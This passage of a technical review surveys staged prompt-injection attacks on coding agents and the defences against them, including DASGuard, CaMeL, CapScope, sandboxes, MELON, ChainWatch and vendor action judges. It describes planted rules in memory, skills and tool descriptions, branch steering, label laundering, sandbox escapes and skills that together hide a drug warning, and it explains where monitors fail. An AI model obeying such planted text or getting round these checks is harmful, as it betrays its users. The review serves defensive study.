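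*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar contrast. AgentDojo's attacks on GPT-5.4 had a success rate of at most 1 percent. The researchers then tested the same model in OpenClaw with attacks on saved instructions, memory and skills. Outside text got the agent to save the attacker's instructions in 64.7 percent of cases. In separate cases where those instructions were already in place, the agent carried out the harmful action 44.7 percent of the time.

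Li and colleagues also selected attacks that had worked, but they used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so GPT-5.4's rates should be less inflated than on ClawTrojan. In both benchmarks, the attacks worked best on the model that had helped select them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most vulnerable of Li and colleagues' four models in OpenClaw on both kinds of attack, at 81.3 and 90.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 was the most vulnerable of the three undefended models on ClawTrojan.

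The location of the attacker's text may explain part of the contrast with AgentDojo. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) kept the attacker's text the same and changed only where it appeared. None of the 403 attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded when the text was in a tool's output. When it was in the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool, success rates ranged from 18.1 to 40.5 percent across AgentDojo's four task areas.

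Neither version split the attack into stages, so the change of location alone raised the score from zero to a substantial one. ClawTrojan often puts its hidden instructions in memory or project files, where an agent may treat them as normal working context. Its higher success rates could come from that placement, from the staging or from both.

### How DASGuard works

DASGuard, whose name stands for detect, attribute and sanitize, checks each file change or tool call before the harness carries it out. It first needs a record of where each piece of content came from.

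**Labelling sources.** DASGuard keeps a graph in which each node v is a piece of content, such as a user message or a file, and each link shows that one piece derives from another. The label L(v) is

- trusted, if v comes from the user or the system;
- clean, if v is in the workspace and doesn't overlap with anything DASGuard flagged earlier;
- untrusted, in all other cases.

If flagged text turns up again in a file or a new action, DASGuard marks that content as compromised and scans it again.

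**Detecting control content.** DASGuard looks for passages that could direct the agent's later behaviour. It pays particular attention to text on its way into memory, policy files or the instructions for tools and skills. For a file edit, it makes the change in a separate copy first and scans only the parts that changed. A passage s gets the score

D(s) = max{R(s), E(s), M(s)}.

R measures how well the passage matches fixed rules, E measures how similar it is in meaning to known examples, and M measures how well it matches earlier findings. D is the highest of the three, so one high score is enough to make D high. DASGuard also joins nearby fragments that together form an instruction.

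DASGuard then attributes the passage by combining its source, its destination, its role (a standing rule, for example) and whether the user authorised it. Authorisation must match both the action and its target. For instance, asking for a release report doesn't authorise a new rule about what all future reports must contain. A user's prohibition takes precedence over a more general permission. A language model may review ambiguous cases but can't override the strictest blocks.

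**Blocking or cleaning the write.** DASGuard blocks an unauthorised passage that would reach a protected target, such as an outside action, a system action or an update to control content. It allows anything the user has clearly authorised. Otherwise, it cleans the passage if the risk score is high enough and the source isn't trusted. Cleaning can mean deleting an instruction, quoting it as information or marking a claim as unverified. The harness then saves the cleaned copy. DASGuard can't repair a message after the agent has sent it, so it blocks unsafe outside actions instead of rewriting them.

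In the release-report attack, this gives DASGuard two chances to stop the attack. It could stop the agent from saving the rule about the diagnostic section, because the rule came from an outside note and the user never asked for it. If it missed that, it could still stop the agent from copying the private notes.

### What the source labels contribute

When Tan and colleagues removed DASGuard's source labels, which mark where text came from, step success rose from 15.8 to 92.7 percent, almost the same as with MELON. Full-chain success rose from 5.9 to 82.6 percent. Removing the record of what DASGuard had flagged in earlier steps raised step success only to 20.1 percent.

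This makes sense because an attacker's rule can be worded exactly like one from the user. "Include a diagnostic section in every release report" is a reasonable standing instruction if the user wrote it. A detector can classify the sentence as an instruction, but whether the agent should save it depends on where it came from.

The size of the increase partly reflects DASGuard's design. Several of its decisions depend on the labels, so removing them may have disabled much of the system. For example, if the stripped-down version treated every source as trusted, it would never have cleaned anything. The experiment shows that DASGuard needs its labels, but it doesn't show that adding labels to another defence would help as much.

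*ZoneClaw* offers some support from a different design, which stores outside claims in a low-trust part of the agent's memory. No attacks succeeded in 60 trials of the full system. When the system did not distinguish between levels of trust, 39 of 60 attacks succeeded, and 50 of 60 succeeded with no defence.

A source label also doesn't show whether text is true or useful. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested a memory system that ranks content from outside sources lower. When most of the outside content was harmless, a strong penalty raised accuracy under attack from 32 to 70 percent. But when the evidence needed to answer questions came from outside, the same approach excluded all of it, and accuracy fell to 4 percent.

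DASGuard is less drastic because it can keep outside text as information. It could still reject outside instructions that a user wants the agent to adopt, such as a project's coding rules. ClawTrojan can't measure this problem well because none of its control steps contains an injected instruction, even a harmless one. An untrusted instruction in this benchmark is almost always an attack, which favours a defence that relies on source labels.

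Labels can also get lost. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can condense a web page into a short memory that keeps the attacker's request but not the fact that it came from a stranger. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes two other routes, in which a trusted tool repeats the text or the attacker plants false corroboration. The paper proves that a defence can't reliably stop such attacks if it judges memories only by their content or by a record of how they were derived. It concludes that the system must permanently label each memory with its origin when first writing it.

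DASGuard keeps a derivation record and recognises flagged text partly by overlap. A summary that rewords the text could weaken both. The attack through Sentry's own agent, Seer, shows that this is a practical concern, because the coding agent received a stranger's instruction as if it were a colleague's recommendation.

### False alarms and attackers who know the defence

DASGuard's false positive rate of 13.0 percent corresponds to 12 of the 92 control steps. If the steps were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 8 to 21 percent. The uncertainty is greater than that because the steps come from only 23 tasks, and a few tasks could account for most of the false alarms.

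At a false-alarm rate of 13 percent, a session of 20 independent harmless steps would have a 94 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Everyday work may cause fewer, since the controls include tasks designed to look risky. Tan and colleagues suggest sending doubtful cases to the user and consider the extra work acceptable. But few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command, so sending more decisions to users could also let more attacks through.

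None of the attackers in ClawTrojan knew about DASGuard, and Tan and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested such attacks against a filter called PIGuard, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AgentDojo tasks. PIGuard reduced the success of a fixed attack to zero, but attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time, more than the fixed attack had achieved with no defence. DASGuard's 15.8 percent was also measured against fixed attacks, and an attacker who designed around its labels might do considerably better.

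## Limits on what an agent may do

A capability limit is a rule outside the model that restricts which tools, data or destinations an action may use. It applies to every action of a given kind, so it can stop an attack that nobody has recognised. In tests, the strictest limits stopped nearly all injected actions, but some also kept agents from finishing many ordinary tasks. No single limit covers all three forms of staged attack.

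### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, builds such limits into the design of the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025. At the time, the software developer Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on the problem in two and a half years and that CaMeL broke the pattern. The system extends his own 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

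1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program. It never reads the emails, web pages or files that the task involves.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls in it.
3. When the program needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a date.
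4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their records, and allows or denies the call. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm a sensitive action.

In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the agent's plan is to read the messages in a chat channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and send Bob the time of a meeting. Someone who plants text in the channel can change the address the model finds but can't add a step to the plan, so the agent will send only that one message.

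The stored records deal with the remaining risk, which is that the message goes to the wrong person. Nikolaou and colleagues give each value v one of four labels. From most to least trusted, these are trusted, user, untrusted and quarantined-model output. A value computed from others gets the least trusted label among them:

label(v) = max{label(u) : u is an input to v},

where a higher label means less trust. Bob's address gets the highest label even if it is correct, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the message.

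CaMeL is deliberately this strict, though *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that distrusting everything derived from outside text could block much of an agent's useful work. In exchange, the labels survive when a model rewords the text, because CaMeL's interpreter keeps them outside the models. But Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, finds gaps in the tracking. For example, if outside text causes a program to skip changing a variable, CaMeL doesn't mark the variable, even though it kept its old value because of that text.

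### An example: installing a project

Suppose a user asks an agent to install a software project and run its tests. The project's setup notes suggest registering an MCP server that searches the documentation, and the suggestion may be sincere. The steps in a CaMeL-style plan would be to read the notes, extract the names of the required packages, install them and run the tests. The privileged model writes this plan without reading the notes, and the user didn't ask for a new tool, so the plan has no registration step. The suggestion stays in a variable as text, and the agent doesn't act on it.

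The user may really need the server, however. If the request mentioned it, the plan would include a registration step, but the details would still come from the notes. A reasonable policy for that step would be to

allow register(c) only if source(c) is the user or an administrator, or the user has confirmed c,

where c is the complete entry, including the command that starts the server. Here the source is the setup notes, so the interpreter has to show the user the entry and wait for an answer. An administrator could avoid the question by keeping a list of approved servers with fixed commands, from which the plan could take the entry. If the need only becomes clear later, the agent can finish the rest of the job and report what the notes recommend. The user can then make a second request, which leads to a new plan.

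This policy treats sincere and planted suggestions alike, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. But installing software is an awkward task for CaMeL. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues note in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that designs of this kind struggle when outside text specifies the steps, as setup notes do. The privileged model can prepare branches for several common kinds of project, but the notes will influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call malicious influence of this kind "branch steering". In their tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to another website, using a step already in the plan.

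A permitted step can also run code that was never checked against the policy. For example, testing a project runs its own code, and a plan that included the initialisation command from the 0DIN demonstration would have allowed that attack.

Tool registration creates a different problem, because the plan depends on everything the privileged model reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this to include tool descriptions as well as the user's request. If an earlier session registered a tool with a planted description, the privileged model reads the attacker's text as trusted. The same would happen if the harness treated a saved instruction file as trusted. This may be one reason the adapted CaMeL let through most attack steps on ClawTrojan, where planted text is often already in the workspace.

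### Results for CaMeL and its successors

*LACUNA* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one of 949 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 62.5 to 81.4 percent of tasks across the four task areas. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed about half the tasks in three areas but only 1.4 percent of travel tasks. Both models are now old. The large difference between them shows how much the design depends on a planner that can write a working program without seeing the data.

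Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured CaMeL's effect on task completion with newer models. They used the 112 tasks that were possible to complete in AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss may therefore shrink as models get better at planning, although two models are weak evidence of a trend.

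They also divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately. The models differed widely. CaMeL cut the success rate against GPT-4.1 from 36.1 to 0.5 percent, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL.

In all the remaining successful attacks, the coordinating agent copied text from a tool result into its instructions for another agent, which treated those instructions as its user's request. Tenet's attack through Sentry's agent Seer exploited a similar handover. Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for sending each other instructions and data. The instruction channel can't contain anything derived from a tool result, and the receiving agent's planner can't see what is in the data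 channel. With this change no attacks succeeded, and the completion rate on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average. The tests used no policies on individual tool calls, so they show what a fixed plan achieves by itself against injections that weren't staged.

Agents that operate a screen lose much more performance under such limits. Foerster and colleagues report that their version of CaMeL retains up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance, but they count a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. On the same 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first attempt succeeded 28 percent of the time. A user would get the higher figure only with a reliable way to pick the successful attempt.

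Other successors try to let the agent finish more of its legitimate tasks. *SecureClaw* keeps the usual cycle in which the model sees each result before choosing its next action. It completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL in the same evaluation. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, keeps CaMeL's fixed plan but checks it before anything runs. It translates the plan into a model of every order in which the steps could happen, then tests that model against rules about the whole sequence. In the installation example, a rule could require a confirmation step before any registration step. If a plan breaks a rule, the planner receives the offending sequence and can try to repair the plan, so a job is less likely to fail halfway through. Because the method simplifies loops, it can reject some safe plans.

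### Sandboxes and network allow-lists

A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections available to the agent and to anything it starts. A payload runs under the same restrictions whether the agent fetched it or wrote it, which limits the damage it can do. The sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it, which for a coding agent includes the source code and possibly access keys. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) therefore recommends keeping long-lived keys and cloud passwords out of the agent's reach.

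A sandbox limits registration only if the agent can't write to the settings and instruction files that other programs trust. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a report from the security company Pillar, describes seven flaws that let agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity get around their sandboxes. Usually the agent wrote something inside the sandbox that a trusted component outside later acted on. Pillar lists five of the flaws as fixed, while Google downgraded the two in Antigravity because it considered them difficult to exploit.

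A network allow-list names the destinations that the agent and its programs may contact. It mainly prevents them from fetching payloads from unlisted servers, but it can also keep any payload from sending data out. To stop the 0DIN attack, the restrictions would have had to cover DNS lookups as well as web traffic. Listed services can be a problem too, because many carry material from strangers. The package in Tenet's first attack came from npm, which many JavaScript projects need. Trent suggests installing packages through an internal service that offers only approved ones, so that access is limited to individual packages instead of a whole registry.

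An allow-list does little against code the agent writes itself if that code does its damage locally. It also doesn't stop the agent from saving an instruction, though it may limit the instruction's later effects.

### Verified package versions

A reviewer who approves a package or plugin can record a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. The installer then accepts the code only if

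h(installed code) = h(reviewed code).

If someone changes the code after the review, its fingerprint almost certainly won't match the reviewed version's, and the installation stops. This protects against a fetched payload that the attacker swaps in later, and against changes to a component that the user has already registered. It doesn't help if the reviewer missed the attack. For example, an approved skill that tells the agent in plain language to write harmful code passes the check because its text hasn't changed. The check also doesn't cover anything the approved code downloads when it runs.

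Agents also have to check that the plugin code they install matches the reviewed version. In September 2026, *AIR's Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not do this. According to Trent, Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published the flaw, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

### Confirmation before registration

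The harness can also require a person's approval for every registration. This limits attacks that rely on registration but has no effect on a payload that the agent fetches or writes and then runs during the current task. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes something that the user's machine will run automatically, and keeping separate records of which files came from the user, the project and the agent.

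OX Security's objection that users can approve an MCP entry without knowing what it does applies to plugins too. A plugin's skill may call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server (Red Hat, 2026), though the user approved only the installation. A better prompt would list everything the plugin can start, but a long list is hard to judge. Prompts at registration should be less tiring than prompts for every command, because people add tools far less often than agents run commands.

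### Whether coding agents need broad powers

The main objection to all these limits is that a coding agent with few permissions isn't much use. To repair a program, it has to read unfamiliar files, edit source code and run commands, and an attacker can misuse each of these abilities. Nobody knows exactly which files and commands a task will require until the work is under way, so a limit strict enough to block most of what an attacker wants will sometimes block a necessary step too.

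Defenders reply that an agent can have broad powers over a whole job without having all of them everywhere and at all times. Even a coarse restriction can help. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) found that offering a model only the tools its request called for stopped the one attack that had worked.

*LACUNA* limits when an agent can use each permission. The model writes its actions as code, and a compiler rejects any code that uses a permission not available at that point. A developer can allow the agent to read a private file in one phase and use the network in another, so that the code reading the file cannot send it anywhere. In 1,898 attack trials on AgentDojo tasks with two models, eight attacks succeeded. An attacker can still misuse a permission that the task needs at that moment.

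Agents solved fewer tasks when they had to write code that the compiler accepts. In 392 customer-service conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0 percent with LACUNA and 90.0 percent with ordinary tool calls. The paper calls the results "on par", which understates a 14-point difference. With a weaker Gemini model, the rates were 29.1 and 33.2 percent.

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) present CapScope, which limits what coding agents may do. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. The harness turns this prediction into an upper limit on the session's permissions, then gives each agent working on the task only some of those permissions. For instance, the agent that makes the repair can edit the source code, but the agent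 that runs the tests can't.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted an instruction in a README, an instruction file, a skill, a source comment or the test output. The instruction asked for an action that would be normal in other maintenance work, such as running a project utility, but that the repair didn't require. All the versions in the table used the same model and divided the work among agents in the same way.

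| Limits | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the planted actions weren't on it. It covered familiar dangers such as password files and destructive commands, which staged attacks are designed to avoid. The shared policy removed powers that the task didn't need, but every agent still had all the powers the task did need. Dividing those powers among the agents reduced successful attacks from 33 to three without lowering the number of completed repairs.

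CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted version, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of its seven failures happened because the predicted permissions were too narrow. In another two, the test-running agent worked out the correct edit, but the job never passed to an agent that could make it. In the other three, the repair had passed its tests, but the session ran out of time. The slowdown was clearer than the drop in repairs. The average time more than doubled, partly because agents often repeated a planted action after the harness refused it, and the experiment had no user who could tell them to stop.

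CapScope can also prompt the user to approve one missing permission, and the harness records the approval as a new grant. The model can't approve its own request. Bouras and colleagues turned these prompts off for the test, so the results don't show how often a user would have to answer them.

All three successful attacks came through the project's instruction file, which the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that a permission can be wider than its subtask requires, and that planted text can influence how one agent describes a subtask to another. CapScope also relies on a sandbox to control the code that an allowed command runs, so it wouldn't itself stop a payload hidden behind a permitted setup script. The test used one small model and short repairs. Large redesigns and changes to a project's dependencies, where the objection about broad powers is strongest, could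 need many more permissions and approvals.

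## Monitors that watch the plan or the whole sequence

A plan-level monitor checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, so it can flag an action the agent has permission to take, whereas a capability limit applies the same rule whether or not the user would want the action. Claude Code and Codex now include action judges, which check one action at a time. MELON reruns a step with the user's request hidden to check whether outside text is driving the agent's actions. ChainWatch, which exists only as a design, looks for attack patterns across a series of tool calls. The action judges caught most dangerous actions in their makers' tests, but all three approaches have trouble detecting a staged attack whose steps fit the user's task.

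### Judging one action at a time

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, it compares each action it checks with more than 20 blocking rules, a list of exceptions and the user's own messages. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, as do actions that match narrow rules set by the user.

The judge treats whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. Several of the judge's blocking rules apply to staged attacks, such as the rules against running code from outside repositories or changing the agent's own permissions. But by default the judge trusts the repository the user is working in, so a project written by an attacker may be trusted from the start. According to Anthropic's description, an edit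 that plants an instruction in one of the project's files wouldn't reach the judge.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor in Codex, called Auto-review. The agent works inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews only the actions that need to leave it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. The first agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

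Both companies have published detection rates:

| Monitor | Test cases | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 83% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | 94.3% |
| Codex Auto-review | Generated actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 90.3% |
| Codex Auto-review | Generated prompt injections | 99.3% |
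| Codex Auto-review | Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a set of agent runs | 96.1% |

Auto-review denied 0.9 percent of the sandbox exits that users had approved, compared with auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4 percent. The companies used different test cases, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The 99.3 percent figure covers only injections meant to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. It falls to 90.2 percent when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses too minor to block. Neither company gives a separate rate for staged attacks.

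The commissioned evaluation in which no attack succeeded against auto mode better shows what a monitor adds, because it also tested the agents without one. Anthropic reports that only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded on average when its latest models ran without the monitor, so the monitor had almost nothing to stop. The Codex result is more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70 percent. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

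Auto mode did much worse in an outside test that besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. It blocked only 27 of 142 unauthorised actions, and also blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones. The test used requests that left the user's permission unclear, and none of the cases involved injection. The published figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the judge, because the harness automatically allows those kinds of action. The judge missed the other 64, which was 70 percent of the unauthorised actions it saw.

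### Rerunning a step with the request hidden

MELON uses the agent's own model as the test. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that once an injection has taken over an agent, the agent's next action no longer depends much on what the user wanted. If T is the user's request, A the agent's earlier actions and O the tool results it has read, a successful injection gives

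P(next action | T, A, O) ≈ P(next action | O).

MELON checks for this before the harness carries out a tool call:

1. The agent proposes its next tool call as usual.
2. The same model runs again with all the tool results but without the user's request. A neutral request replaces it, such as to summarise the text and follow any instructions in it.
3. MELON stores every tool call that the second run proposes, since that run may reach the injected task sooner.
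4. It compares the agent's proposed call with the stored ones, and stops the agent if any of them is similar enough.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's meetings, and a calendar entry contains an order to email a stranger. MELON's two runs both propose the email, although only one received the user's request, so MELON raises an alarm. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four kinds of injection from 16.06 to 0.24 percent. It roughly doubled the number of model calls.

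MELON also stopped nine of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues regard these alarms as justified because the user hadn't checked the instructions. But coding agents often get such requests, since setting up a project usually means following its setup notes. In the second run, the agent would follow harmless notes as readily as malicious ones, so MELON would probably stop the installation in either case.

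MELON can also miss an attack. In the release-report attack from ClawTrojan, the planted rule matters only when the user asks for a report. The second run has no report to write, so it may never propose a matching action. This could be one reason MELON made so little difference on that benchmark.

Zhu and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee for a version that averages the similarity scores from n reruns, each with a different neutral request. If harmless actions have an expected score μ below the alarm threshold θ, then

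P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ)²).

A matching bound limits the probability of missing an attack whose expected score is above the threshold. With 100 reruns and a gap of 0.2, either error has a probability of at most 0.03 percent. But the bound requires independent scores, and all the reruns use the same text. If a staged attack's expected score is below the threshold, as it might be in the release-report case, adding reruns makes a miss more likely.

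### Looking for a pattern across many calls

Narayan and colleagues designed ChainWatch to examine a session as a sequence:

1. A relay between the agent and its MCP servers records each tool call and response.
2. ChainWatch converts each call into 20 numbers. They describe, for instance, whether the call reads, writes or sends something, how sensitive its inputs are and whether it carries data from an earlier call.
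3. A hidden Markov model assigns each call to one of six attack stages, from reconnaissance to sending data out. This kind of model infers a sequence that nobody can observe (the stages) from one that is visible (the calls), using estimates of how likely each stage is to follow another.
4. Five rules examine the last ten calls. Two of them block the pending call: one when the agent reads sensitive data and then sends it over the network, the other when it changes a configuration late in a suspected attack. The remaining rules send a warning to a person.

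In the banking example, ChainWatch would warn when the agent adds the new payee, then block the transfer. But none of the 20 numbers describes the user's request, so ChainWatch may be unable to distinguish an honest customer from a thief.

Narayan and colleagues haven't built ChainWatch or tested it on live agents or recorded sessions, so it has no measured detection rate or false alarm rate. They traced five published attacks through the design on paper, using values they assigned themselves. They explain that no existing benchmark had the labelled sessions they needed, in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack. They also warn that a rule about sensitive data moving between servers could flag ordinary office work.

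Other monitors assign one score f to the complete run τ and raise an alarm when

f(τ) ≥ θ.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) defines τ as all the tool calls with their inputs and results. That record leaves out much of what happens on the machine. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) notes that ChainWatch and several similar monitors work from tool descriptions, tool calls and results. In the 0DIN attack, such a record would contain the initialisation command but not necessarily the script's DNS lookup. ChainWatch would miss the command too if the agent ran it with the harness's own tool, because its relay covers only MCP servers.

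### When the user is the attacker

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, first posted in September 2025), the best-known study of harmful chains, concerns malicious users. Its 483 attacks are chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last call does visible harm. In one example, the agent compresses an important document, deletes the original as a duplicate and then deletes all compressed files. Attackers had up to three attempts at the last step and succeeded in 91.2 percent of cases on average across eight models, all now old.

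The chain itself accounts for only part of that success. Across 390 cases, attackers who asked for the final action in a single message succeeded 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.1 percent for the full method. The full method also allowed more attempts, which may explain some of the gap. On 32 tasks with real MCP tools, where the attacker had to find out what data was there, the full method succeeded 35.5 percent of the time.

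Li and colleagues tested defences that add instructions to the agent's system prompt. The table gives the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 after each attempt.

| Added instructions | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Summarise what the user has been trying to do | 79.3% | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms against benefits before each call | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% |
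| ToolShield: lessons from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

The harm-and-benefit prompt worked best at first but lost most of its advantage as the attacker revised the request in response to the agent. ToolShield held up better, though it had learned from attacks in the same environments. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning about the whole sequence isn't enough, but they tested it only in the agent that was also trying to complete the task, not in a separate monitor. They mention one such monitor, MAGE, whose developers report large reductions on recordings of these attacks, where the attacker can't adapt to the monitor.

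Li and colleagues leave indirect injection to future work. Their main finding, that harmless-looking calls can combine to cause harm, should still apply to it, but their success rates don't. A STAC attacker writes every request, can invent the earlier conversation and can retry after a refusal, whereas someone who has planted text in a README usually can't respond to the agent so freely. In a STAC attack, the monitor also has no honest request to compare the actions with, and MELON would leave the malicious request out of its rerun.

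### Long attacks through content the agent reads

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of attacker in 644 cases. Users carry out two of its five attack types. In the other three, text that the agent reads gradually changes its goal, adds a task or plants false memories.

For the attacks that add a task, Jiang and colleagues compared a single injected message with injections spread over several steps. They then tested two defences against the multi-step injections. One repeats the user's request in every round, and the other uses a small classifier to scan tool results for malicious instructions.

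| Model | Single message | Several steps | Several steps, request repeated | Several steps, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 68.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 31.9% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

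This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of staging than the contrast between AgentDojo and ClawTrojan does. The relative increase was largest for GPT-5.1, which resisted nearly all the single messages. But the single message followed a fixed template, while the attacker could adapt the longer injections to the agent's responses, so some of the increase may come from adaptation.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for single messages generally don't work well against long attacks. Their classifier results look better, at least for added tasks, but against false memories the classifier reduced the attack success rate for GPT-5.1 only from 51.3 to 38.5 percent. The results also cover only attacks, not harmless tasks, and a classifier of the same type flagged 61.86 percent of harmless tasks in the MELON tests. Neither defence examines the agent's sequence of actions.

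### Skills that cause harm only together

One study, *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), did test a monitor that reads the whole run. It divided each attack among an average of 3.25 skills so that each altered skill would pass a scan by itself. In a system for reviewing prescriptions, for example, one skill plays down a medicine that the patient recently stopped taking. Another lowers the severity of any interaction with it, and a third leaves low-priority warnings out of the summary, so the doctor never sees the warning about the interaction.

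The 213 attacks had an average success rate of 89.4 percent across three harnesses and eight models. The researchers had kept only attacks that worked during development, which raises that figure. They tested four defences on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini. AgentDoG, which inspects the complete run, caught 17.5 percent of the attacks. The other three, which rely on policies, rules for individual calls or checks graded by risk, caught between 8.2 and 11.1 percent.

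Having a language model read all the skills in a case together before installation helped little. It flagged 17.0 percent of the altered sets, but also 11.8 percent of the originals. The model did better when told to describe what each skill does, work out what the skills would do in combination, and imagine a situation in which the result would be unsafe. This procedure cut the approval rate by more than 30 percentage points for attacks that pass from one skill to the next, and by less for other kinds.

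AgentDoG's result contrasts sharply with that of Pramod and colleagues, whose full-history monitor caught nearly all prompt injections. Those injections came from AgentDojo, where the attacker wants the agent to do something the user didn't ask for. In the prescription example, the agent produces the summary the doctor wanted, and the only sign of harm is a missing warning. A complete record is of limited use if the monitor has no information about what the result should contain. A staged attack that ends by running a stranger's code should be easier to recognise, because the harmful step is an action rather than an omission.

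### When every step fits the request

Even then, the action may look like part of the job, which weakens the main evidence an action judge relies on. Bayes' rule shows by how much. If F is the finding that an action fits the request, then

odds of attack given F = prior odds × P(F | attack) / P(F | harmless).

Suppose 98 percent of harmless actions fit the user's request. A crude injection that orders the agent to forward the user's inbox during a bug fix might appear to fit 5 percent of the time, and the steps of a staged attack might fit 90 percent of the time. If a monitor finds that an action fits, the odds of the crude attack fall to about a twentieth of what they were, but the odds of the staged attack fall by only 8 percent.

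A judge that gives weight to the user's consent can make this worse. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. That is reasonable for an honest request, but an attacker benefits if the judge mistakes a planted step for something the user wanted. Anthropic's judge makes this kind of mistake even without an attacker, and the company says it hasn't found a change to the judge's instructions that fixes the problem with acceptable trade-offs.

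Defenders can reply that a monitor can consider where each instruction came from as well as how well it fits. In the documentation server example, it could ask the user first because the idea came from the project's notes. DASGuard's source labels serve this purpose.

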